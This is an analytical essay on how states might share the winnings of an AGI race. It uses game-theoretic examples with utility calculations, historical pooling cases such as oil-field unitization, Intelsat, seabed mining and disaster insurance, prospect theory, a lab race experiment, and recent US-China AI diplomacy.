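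Some states have no real chance of winning but control something the leaders need. If a supplier of advanced chips could raise the two leaders' joint chance of winning from 80% to 90%, each leader's half would be worth about 2,130 units instead of 910. Forethought suggests that such states could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines from the United States, or to sell them to China. Other countries could close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it.

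A state might also bargain with its power to obstruct. If it had a 5% chance of wrecking the prize and leaving two equal leaders with 1 unit each, the leaders would together give up as much as 3,470 units to remove the threat. But rewarding such restraint would give other states a reason to acquire the same power.

A state with a dangerous AI programme could offer to stop it. If the programme carried a 1% chance of a catastrophe that left each leader with 0.01 units, stopping it would be worth about 1,230 units to the pair. A state could make this offer even with no chance of winning the race, as long as it had enough computing power to cause an accident.

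Most countries have less to offer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines a middle power in AI as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can influence how companies deploy their models, through its market, regional standing or regulations. The paper also cites a critic, Leicht, who holds that using domestic rules to constrain frontier development was always of little use and is now counterproductive. If he is right, a pool that allocated shares only according to what members added would give most of these countries very little.

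### Groups that could break away

In economics, a division is in the core if no group of members could leave and make all of its own members better off. Equal shares are in the core in the five-state example. If the two leaders left, each would need about 13,400 units whenever either of them won to do as well as with a guaranteed 2,000, but the whole prize is only 10,000. Shares in proportion to the odds are also in the core. The core therefore excludes some bad bargains but still allows many different divisions.

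It also assumes that everyone joins. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) objects that participation in environmental treaties is far from universal. Researchers who study those treaties usually ask whether any member would gain by leaving and whether any outsider would gain by joining. A small group can be stable on both counts while most countries stay outside.

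Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, add that a threat to break away is credible only if the new group would itself hold together. In one of their examples, ten people each earn 3 units with a 40% probability and 2 units otherwise in every period, and nobody can enforce their promises to share. If people could leave only one at a time, all ten could stay together and achieve 85% of the possible gains from insurance. When several people can leave together, only pairs and trios hold together. The ten then do best by forming three trios and leaving one person out, which achieves 34% of the possible gains on average.

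More risk can break a group up as well as hold it together. Genicot and Ray find that, in a community of three, as risk rises it first becomes possible for all three to share. At a higher level of risk, the trio breaks up because pairs gain so much from sharing that two people with good incomes would abandon the third. At a still higher level, the trio becomes stable again.

Genicot and Ray show that stable groups can't grow beyond a certain size, because each extra person eventually adds almost nothing to the insurance. Bold and Broer, in *economic risk sharing revisited*, build on the same point to study how rural households choose whom to share risk with. Before the race ends, though, the final member of a pool of states can be worth as much as an earlier one, because admitting the last possible winner removes all the remaining risk of losing the prize to an outsider.

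After the race, a breakaway group is a greater danger. Suppose four members with equal shares control the prize jointly, and any majority could seize it. Three could expel the fourth and raise their shares from 2,500 units to 3,333. But two of those three could then expel the third and take 5,000 each. A state that joined the plot without knowing who would be expelled next would have a one-in-three chance of ending up with 1 unit. With logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth only about 290 units, so the pool of four should hold. A pool of three would not hold, because two members could expel the third and have nothing further to fear from each other.

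### When the strongest stay out

Insurers worry about adverse selection, in which the people most likely to make a claim are the most eager to buy a policy. In an AGI pool, the states least likely to win the race would be the most eager to join. If the shares don't reflect each state's chance of winning, the strongest state may refuse to join, which would make the pool less attractive to the next strongest.

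Suppose the five states have square-root utility and would share the prize equally. The state with a 45% chance of winning values racing at about 2,075 units, so it rejects a guaranteed 2,000. The other four have a joint chance of 55%, so a quarter of the prize if one of them wins is worth only about 780 units to each. The state with a 35% chance values racing at 1,271 units, so it leaves too. The last three would still pool, but each claim would be worth about 150 units.

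The two leaders could prevent this by demanding larger shares, if everyone knows the odds. Hidden strength is harder to deal with. A state with logarithmic utility would reject a guaranteed 20% only if it thought its chance of winning was above about 82.5%. If one of five states refused an equal share and the others took the refusal as honest evidence of its strength, they would have to conclude that their own joint chance was below 17.5%. A chance at a quarter of the prize would then be worth less than 4 units to each of them. A state might also refuse as a bluff, to get better terms.

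States may also stay out because they benefit from a slower race whether or not they join. A catastrophe would harm everyone, as in Tan's model, so if the members of a pool make one less likely by slowing down, outsiders become safer too without promising anything in return.

An outsider that keeps racing gains even more, because its chance of winning rises as the members slow down. Suppose the pool offered the state with a 10% chance a guaranteed 1,000 units. With logarithmic utility, the state would stay out only if that raised its chance of winning to at least 75%, though 31% would be enough with square-root utility. The pool would therefore have to slow down cautiously while a bold rival remained outside, or give that rival a reason to stop racing.

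States that can't race at all pose the opposite problem, because nobody has to consult them. Gan calculates a joint speed limit for laboratories, but it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A pool of leading states could leave out that harm too. If other countries had votes in the pool, they could press for a slower pace.

### Three possible memberships

The table compares three arrangements in the five-state example: a pool of the two leaders, an alliance led by one of them, and a pool open to all. It shows what each arrangement is worth to each state before the race, with logarithmic utility. In the alliance, the strongest state joins the three weakest and takes 52% of the prize, while each ally takes 16%.

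| State's chance | Racing alone | Two leaders only | Strongest state's alliance | All five, equal shares | All five, shares by odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 63 | 910 | 260 | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| 35% | 25 | 910 | 25 | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 121 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% (each of two) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 121 | 2,000 | 500 |

Every state does better in a pool of all five than under any narrower arrangement. These figures do not account for the difficulty of negotiating with more parties, and they are based on the assumption that the leaders have only an 80% joint chance of winning the race.

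If either the United States or China is almost certain to win the race, a deal between those two alone would cover nearly all of the risk with only two signatures. The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose is one such deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty to halt development, also starts with these two countries. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the draft, an executive council initially made up of the United States and China would decide by unanimous consent. Each country added to the council would therefore gain a veto.

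The two governments could begin with smaller steps that don't require trust in a future payment. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposes a working group on how each side uses testing and restrictions to pace frontier AI, and a joint declaration that research on controlling AI is a public good to be shared openly.

In a two-country pool, the promise of sovereignty in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would protect only the two signatories. This is a weakness because a third country without such a promise might withhold chips from both or sell its help to whichever offered more.

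Forethought's tentative plan for an international AGI project proposes an alliance of nine founding countries, led by the United States. The others are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, with the last four included because they are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes. The remaining 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked members.

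Forethought gives the United States a majority because it doubts that Washington would accept less. It concedes that the list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population. It hopes that the allies would check any one government, since each would fear being disempowered by the others. It also suggests that the allies form a bloc before negotiating with the United States, to get better terms.

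Countries in good standing would share 10% of the prize, half of it split equally and half by population. Each share would be small but still worth having. If 150 countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would receive about 8 of the prize's 10,000 units. By comparison, a state with a 5% chance of winning the race values that chance at 1.6 units.

The alliance is a poor substitute for a deal with the main rival. In the table, the alliance is worth 260 units to the strongest state, while an even split with the rival is worth 910. To match the even split, the allies' chips, money and talent would have to raise the alliance's chance of winning from 65% to about 80%. Forethought would invite China to join, though not as a founder, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join.

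*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, such as giving money or monitored use of AI models, from power-sharing, which changes the balance of power between the giver and the recipient. Benefits might persuade allies to adopt common safety rules, as in Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal for a US-led coalition. But if China gave up its own programme in return for benefits, the giver could withdraw them at any time, so China might demand a share of control over the most advanced systems.

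Among the detailed plans, Bostrom's proposal for open investment comes closest to a pool open to all. Charities or public funds could buy shares for people who have no money to invest. Bostrom expects powerful investors in many countries to defend the project's property rights because their wealth would depend on them. He doubts that current power-holders would accept a more equal project run by the United Nations. Forethought thinks such a project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but expects it to require more concessions to authoritarian governments and to risk deadlock in the Security Council.

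A small group of states could also found the pool quickly and reserve shares for later members. The first treaty would have to set the reserved fraction, because the founders would have less reason to give anything up once they were further ahead. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats the satellite consortium as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together.

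### Odds, population or need

Shares in proportion to each state's odds of winning are the easiest for the leading states to accept, because they match what each expects on average from racing. But most countries have almost no chance of winning, so this rule would give them almost nothing, even though a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone. It would also reward a state for whatever put it ahead, including luck and a willingness to neglect safety.

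Dividing the prize by population treats people equally. It also maximizes total utility if everyone has the same logarithmic utility function. Harsanyi's argument suggests that people who didn't know which country they would live in would choose this rule. Forethought expects deals to come closer to such an outcome the more equally uncertain the parties are, and to depend more on threats once each side knows its strength. A leading government already knows much about its own.

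Bostrom puts the United States at 4.2% of the world's population and 26% of its economic output. The next table uses these figures to show how confident of winning the United States could be and still prefer each share to racing alone.

| Rule for a pool of all countries | US share of 10,000 units | Highest chance at which it signs, log r | Highest chance at which it signs, √r |
|---|---|---|---|
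| Present economic output | 2,600 | 85% | 50% |
| Population | 420 | 66% | 20% |
| Equal shares for 193 countries | 52 | 43% | 6% |

A cautious United States with a 45% chance of winning would prefer its population share to racing alone. It would still refuse a wider pool shared out by population, because it would do better from an even split with China, which would be worth 910 units if the two had a joint chance of 80%. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would get 1,700 units by population and would prefer the wider pool.

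Sharing by need would direct resources to the people they would help most, but it would leave the richest countries, which are the most likely to win, with little or nothing. A leading country that received less than its fallback would refuse to sign, however small its chance of winning.

The states could divide part of the prize by need or population and the rest by their odds of winning the race. If the two leaders in the five-state example got nothing from the first part, both would still prefer the wider pool to a deal between themselves as long as that part was no more than about 74% of the prize with logarithmic utility, or about 8% with square-root utility.

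If the two leaders each had a 49% chance, the limits would fall to about 14% for cautious leaders and 2% for bolder ones. Two cautious leaders would then accept the 10% that Forethought sets aside for countries in good standing, but two bolder ones would leave the rest of the world out.

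## What past pools and studies of risk-taking show

No group of states has agreed in advance to divide the winnings of a contest for dominance. Companies and governments have pooled smaller prizes and losses, and their experience provides evidence on parts of the case for an AGI deal. None of these pools had a member that could refuse to pay without fearing retaliation from the others.

### Oil fields before and after drilling

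In the United States, oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, even if it has flowed from under a neighbour's land. Firms with leases on the same reservoir therefore race to drain it. They drill too many wells and release the natural pressure that pushes oil upwards, so much of the oil stays in the ground. The remedy is unitization, in which one firm runs the whole field and the owners divide the net revenue by a fixed formula. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) cites a trade journal's estimate that early unitization could recover two to five times as much oil from some fields as a race would.

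Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil field unitization*, found that private talks on pooling an oil field generally fail even though the owners have so much to gain, mainly because they have different information about what their leases are worth. Before anyone drills, the leases look much alike and a simple formula is enough to divide the shares. Once drilling starts, each firm knows its own part of the field best and has reason to exaggerate its value. On the Prentice field in west Texas, estimates of the open space in the rock differed by 60 to 100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years.

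Different laws in three states allowed Libecap and Wiggins to compare early and late bargaining.

| State | When owners usually formed a unit | Approval required | Output from fieldwide units, 1948 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | During exploration | Majority | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After developing the field | 63%, weighted by acreage | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | After developing the field | Unanimous | 0% | 20% |

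These states differed in more than timing. On federal land, firms that unitized could also keep their leases longer and hold more acreage. But the same benefits applied to older federal fields where firms had drilled before they negotiated, and talks there dragged on much as they did in Texas. Salt Creek, Wyoming's largest field, was discovered in 1917 and not unitized until 1939. This comparison is the best evidence from the oil fields for the argument that states in the AGI race should sign before they learn who is ahead.

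The federal contracts also reduced what an owner could lose by signing early. Only leases over proven oil shared the revenue, in proportion to their acreage, and officials redrew the boundaries as new wells revealed more of the field. An AGI treaty could do something similar by fixing the formula at the start and deciding later which resources it covers.

The firms that held out against pooling an oil field were usually small ones with very productive leases. If a large firm with leases all over the field delayed, its losses on some leases cancelled its gains on others, but a small firm bore little of the damage that delay did to the reservoir. The small firms also opposed laws that would have made them join. States in an AGI race are more like the small firms, because few have a stake in a rival's success that would make up for losing.

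Incomplete agreements were expensive too. The owners of the Slaughter field in Texas ended up with 28 separate units and spent about $156 million on 427 wells along the boundaries to stop oil from crossing them. Two rival pools of states might likewise spend heavily on guarding against each other.

Owners can still disagree after they have all signed a formula for dividing revenue. At Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, the owners held different shares in the gas at the top of the reservoir than in the oil below it. They quarrelled over how to run the field because a plan that raised the value of the gas could lower the value of the oil, and vice versa. There was less trouble in fields where each owner's share of the costs matched its share of the output, which supports sharing the cost of AGI along with the prize.

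Oil fields test whether rivals can agree on shares while they are uncertain who will gain most, but not whether the winner of an AGI race would hand over the shares it had promised. That is because courts enforce contracts to run a field as one unit, Oklahoma could compel a minority to join, and a firm that strikes the richest well can't use it to seize its neighbours' land.

### Satellites and seabed minerals

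Eleven countries founded the satellite consortium Intelsat in 1964 under interim terms. Each member's investment share determined what it paid and how many votes it had, and the negotiators based the first shares on forecasts of international telephone traffic. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, started with 61%. Its share could fall as new members joined, but only to slightly more than half. Even so, Comsat could not make important decisions without some support from other members.

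The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, were less favourable to the United States. Each member's share now depended on its use of the satellites, so shares changed as traffic grew elsewhere, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. By the 1980s Comsat's share had fallen to roughly a quarter. The leading state had accepted a review that ended its majority, whereas one would expect a leader in the AGI race to refuse.

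The United States had a reason to accommodate its partners, though, because an international telephone call needs a ground station at both ends, and a satellite system without partners would have been of little use. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would not need its partners in this way. The United States was also clearly ahead in satellites when it signed, so Intelsat is evidence about whether a leader will share control and revise the terms, but it provides little evidence about insurance between states that don't know who will lead. The Soviet Union, the main rival, stayed out and set up its own network, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971.

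The agreement on deep-seabed mining is closer to a deal over a prize of unknown size. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the minerals of the deep seabed to be the common heritage of mankind. Many people then expected companies to make fortunes from nodules, lumps on the ocean floor that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 set out how to share the proceeds. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal estimated value, and an international authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company. The miner would pay a royalty of 5% that later rose to 12%, or a lower royalty plus part of its profits. It might also have to sell its technology to the authority's company.

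The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Nobody knew how much seabed mining would earn, but everybody had a good idea of who would earn it, because only a few countries, including these three, had companies that could mine the seabed at all. For these three, the convention was closer to a tax than to insurance, since most other countries had almost no chance of having to pay.

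In 1994, long after hopes of quick profits had faded, governments rewrote the terms to bring in the industrial countries. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the detailed payment schedule, and guaranteed the largest economy a seat on the authority's council. Britain and Germany joined. The United States signed the new agreement but never ratified the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under American law, outside the international system.

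The case shows that states can divide a prize before anybody has seen it, but that the division is worth little if the states most likely to win have not agreed to it. By refusing to join, the United States kept its freedom to mine and gained better terms. A probable winner of an AGI race could hope for the same by holding out.

### Pools of states that pay for disasters

Some governments already insure one another, at least in part, against ruinous losses. In 2004 Hurricane Ivan caused damage in Grenada worth about twice the country's annual output. Three years later, 16 Caribbean governments started the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF), which later expanded to Central America. Each member pays a yearly premium for the cover it chooses. The facility feeds measurements of wind, rain or ground movement into a model that estimates the loss, and pays within about two weeks,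 without waiting for a damage inspection.

The payouts are small compared with the losses. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, CCRIF paid the government about $71 million under its cyclone policy. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank put the physical damage at $8.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much. The insurance is meant to provide emergency cash, and a government that wanted full cover would need to pay far higher premiums.

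African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, runs a similar pool, mainly for drought. Kenya, Mauritania, Niger and Senegal bought the first policies in 2014, and all of them except Kenya soon received payouts, which totaled about $26 million. More than 30 states have signed the agency's treaty, but only a minority buy cover in a typical year.

One of its early payouts shows how much a pool depends on the way it measures losses. In 2016 Malawi declared an emergency after a drought left more than six million people short of food. The agency calculated, using its model, that too few people were affected to justify a payment. The model was based on a slow-ripening maize, but many farmers had switched to a faster variety that needed rain at a different time. After checking with farmers, the agency corrected the model and agreed to pay about $8 million, but the money came months late.

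An AGI treaty would have the same difficulty deciding when a state has won. If it defined victory by computing capacity, for example, a state might gain a decisive strategic advantage through better software without owing anyone a share. A losing state would then have to appeal to the winner, whereas the Malawian government could appeal to an agency that wanted to keep its members.

Disaster pools show that governments will give up money to avoid a worse outcome, even when they have other urgent uses for it. Members pay in advance, commercial reinsurers cover much of the risk, and foreign donors supplied capital to both pools, so the pools don't rely on members that escape disaster to hand over money afterwards. An AGI pool could not collect the winner's payment in advance, because it would be far larger than anything the members own today.

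### Why countries share so little of their income risk

Apart from disaster risk, countries leave most of their economic risk unshared. If they pooled it fully, each country's consumption would depend on world income, and a bad year at home would hardly affect it. Consumption would then move together across countries more closely than output does. The economists David Backus, Patrick Kehoe and Finn Kydland showed in 1992 that it moves together less closely.

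Bent Sørensen and Oved Yosha estimated in 1998 that about 60% of a shock to a European country's output reached its consumers in the same year. Their earlier work with Pierfederico Asdrubali had put the figure for American states at 25%. Much of the difference arose because Americans hold shares in businesses all over the country, so income from other states cushions a local slump. Income from foreign assets gave countries almost no protection, and they softened shocks mostly by saving and borrowing.

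In *Macro Markets* (1993), the economist Robert Shiller proposed sharing much more by having investors trade long-lived securities that paid out a fraction of a country's national income. People in Japan, for instance, could sell claims on Japan's future income and buy claims on everyone else's. The idea resembles a guaranteed share of AGI, except that buyers would pay a market price.

Governments have issued a few securities of this kind, usually as part of a debt restructuring. From 2005, Argentina gave its creditors warrants that paid out when the economy grew fast enough. It later changed how it calculated growth and reported a figure for 2013 that fell below the threshold. In 2023 the High Court in London ordered it to pay about 1.3 billion euros. Argentina itself measured the growth that determined how much it owed, and investors recovered their losses only because the contract came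 under English law.

One explanation for why countries share so little is that the benefits are small. Suppose a country's income is equally likely to be 2% above or 2% below its trend. With logarithmic utility, it would give up only about 0.02% of its income to remove the risk. A state with the same attitude to risk would give up 98% of its average payoff to remove the risk of an AGI race at even odds. Harold Cole and Maurice Obstfeld argued in 1991 that trade already provides some insurance, because the price of a country's exports tends to rise when it produces less of them. If small benefits are the main explanation, we can learn little from the record about whether states would share an enormous prize.

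Weak enforcement would be a bigger problem for an AGI pool. Patrick Kehoe and Fabrizio Perri showed in 2002 that a model in which countries can default on their debts, but lose access to world markets if they do, fits several features of the data better than a model of full risk sharing. Countries are most tempted to leave after a run of good years, as households in a village pool are. A state that won the AGI race might not need world markets at all, so the threat of losing access might not keep it in the pool.

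Other economists blame the cost of trading across borders, or the danger that an insured government would do less to promote growth. Shiller emphasised that people find such markets unfamiliar and don't think of their country's income as a risk they could sell. These explanations can all be partly true, and economists can't tell from data on ordinary recessions which would matter most if a single payment were larger than the world economy.

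### Whether governments dislike gambles

Disaster insurance suggests that governments are risk-averse, but psychologists have found that people can be cautious when choosing between gains and take risks when choosing between losses. In a 1979 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of participants preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000.

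Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains this by assuming that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. Losses hurt more than equal gains please, but each further unit of loss hurts a little less, so people will gamble to avoid a sure loss. They also give small chances too much weight. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the size of these effects:

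value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

"Advances in Prospect Theory" estimates that people treat a 10% chance of a gain as if it were about 19%, and a 50% chance as if it were 42%.

The table compares the AGI race with an equal share of the prize, assuming that governments value the race in this way and measure outcomes relative to the 10 units each holds now.

| Number of equal states | Weight given to the chance of winning | Value of racing in sure units | Equal share |
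|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 3,720 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 26% | 2,150 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 19% | 1,460 | 1,000 |

If there were two powers, they would still sign, but five would narrowly prefer to race and ten would clearly prefer to. With logarithmic utility, the share was hundreds of times more valuable than racing for each of ten states. Here, a small chance at the prize is attractive because falling from 10 units to 1 matters little compared with a possible gain of nearly 10,000.

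These estimates come from 25 graduate students who chose between gambles worth at most a few hundred dollars, with no risk to their independence, so they are not a reliable guide to choices about a prize that covers the world. But the result does show that a dislike of losses is not enough for pooling, which requires governments to care much less about the second half of the prize than about the first.

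The choice also depends on the reference point. A government that already feels entitled to dominance would see a guaranteed 5,000 units as a loss of 5,000. By the same estimates, it would rather take an even chance of losing everything. A country that worries about falling behind might therefore accept a proposal to share the prize more readily than one that takes its lead for granted.

Political scientists have disputed how well any of this applies to leaders. Rose McDermott used prospect theory to explain why President Carter attempted a very risky rescue of American hostages in Iran in 1980, when his position at home and abroad was getting worse. Jack Levy, who was sympathetic to the theory, warned that a leader's reference point is hard to establish independently. If scholars infer it from the decision they want to explain, almost any gamble can look like an attempt to avoid a loss.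 Leaders also decide with advisers, who may correct their mistakes or make the same ones.

Experience in office doesn't seem to stop wording from affecting how people choose between risks. In a 2018 study of several hundred sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, Lior Sheffer and colleagues found that choices about risk depended strongly on whether the question described outcomes as gains or losses. The questions were hypothetical, but the participants were the kind of people who might vote on a treaty.

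Leaders may also gamble because their own interests differ from their country's. Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that some leaders expect prison, exile or death after even a moderate defeat. They have little more to lose from a complete defeat, so they fight on in the hope of victory. He used this to explain why Germany's leaders raised their war aims in the First World War as their prospects worsened.

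An AGI deal could put a leader in a similar position. Suppose the public would remove any leader who signed away half of the prize. The country might value the race at 100 units and the deal at 5,000, but the leader could keep office only by racing and winning, so any chance of victory would be better for the leader than signing. A leader who expected to be overthrown after losing the race, but could survive with a guaranteed share, might instead prefer to sign.

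### A laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, published July 2026) tests more directly how people behave when they fall behind. It analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing what the other would do.

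Safe development moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each additional round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money. But the more often a winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

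Under these rules, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each, from nine rounds of small payments and half of the prize. A player who always chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent could expect about 109 units in the 10% group but only 12 in the 90% group. Even so, people in the 90% group often chose Unsafe, perhaps partly because a player who always chose Safe against one who always chose Unsafe could expect only about 5 units.

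Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players did not act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe. The second result raises a doubt about the case for pooling, which relies on risk aversion to explain what states will do. But the players never had the option of a guaranteed share, so the experiment can't show whether the cautious ones would have taken it.

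The results in the paper's title come from later, exploratory analysis. The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous choice. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter.

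The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the evidence about copying an opponent. The estimated effect of falling behind was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It was slightly in the opposite direction after a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these findings are associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

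Individual players are also weak evidence about states for other reasons. They could lose only what they had earned in the game, which was designed to last about nine rounds on average, and they answered to nobody. A government has ministries, intelligence agencies, allies, and rivals at home, and it may spend years on one decision. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe with AGI could ruin both sides. The players also competed for a prize that went entirely to the winner unless they tied. The same game could easily be run with the loser guaranteed 10%, 25% or half of the prize, to test the claim that sharing slows a race.

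If states respond to one another as these players did, visible restraint by one side could encourage the other to slow down. A secret programme would be especially damaging once discovered, because the rival would have a reason to copy it and would also be behind.

### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have started to talk about the dangers of advanced AI but have agreed on very little. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials came to the first formal talks in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated that as an academic question and quickly turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries still agreed later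 that year to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China calls it the AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which describe its purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". This could include how to share the benefits, but neither statement commits the two countries to discussing that.

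Later accounts suggest a narrower agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed methods for testing models before release, ways to keep humans in control, and direct alerts about serious incidents. He did not mention dividing profits, access to the winner's systems, or paying the side that falls behind. Public reports up to late November give no indication that the dialogue has covered these three topics.

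Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither country should launch a major operation without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the two sides agreed in principle to explore an incident channel, but its scope remains unclear.

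The United States and China have continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump doesn't want to share that lead with China, and he told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

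Xi has talked more about sharing, though mostly with other countries. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he has promoted open-source AI, offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities, and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These offers are aid and give no country a claim on what China would control if it won the race.

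Cooperation is difficult partly because both sides think they can win. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that the modest results in September might be about as much as the relationship allows. If each side is confident enough of winning, no fixed split of the prize will satisfy both.

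The incident channel could still help build the reporting system that a pool would need. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. A treaty that guaranteed each state a share would require much more information of the same kind, including how capable each country's best systems were and who controlled them.
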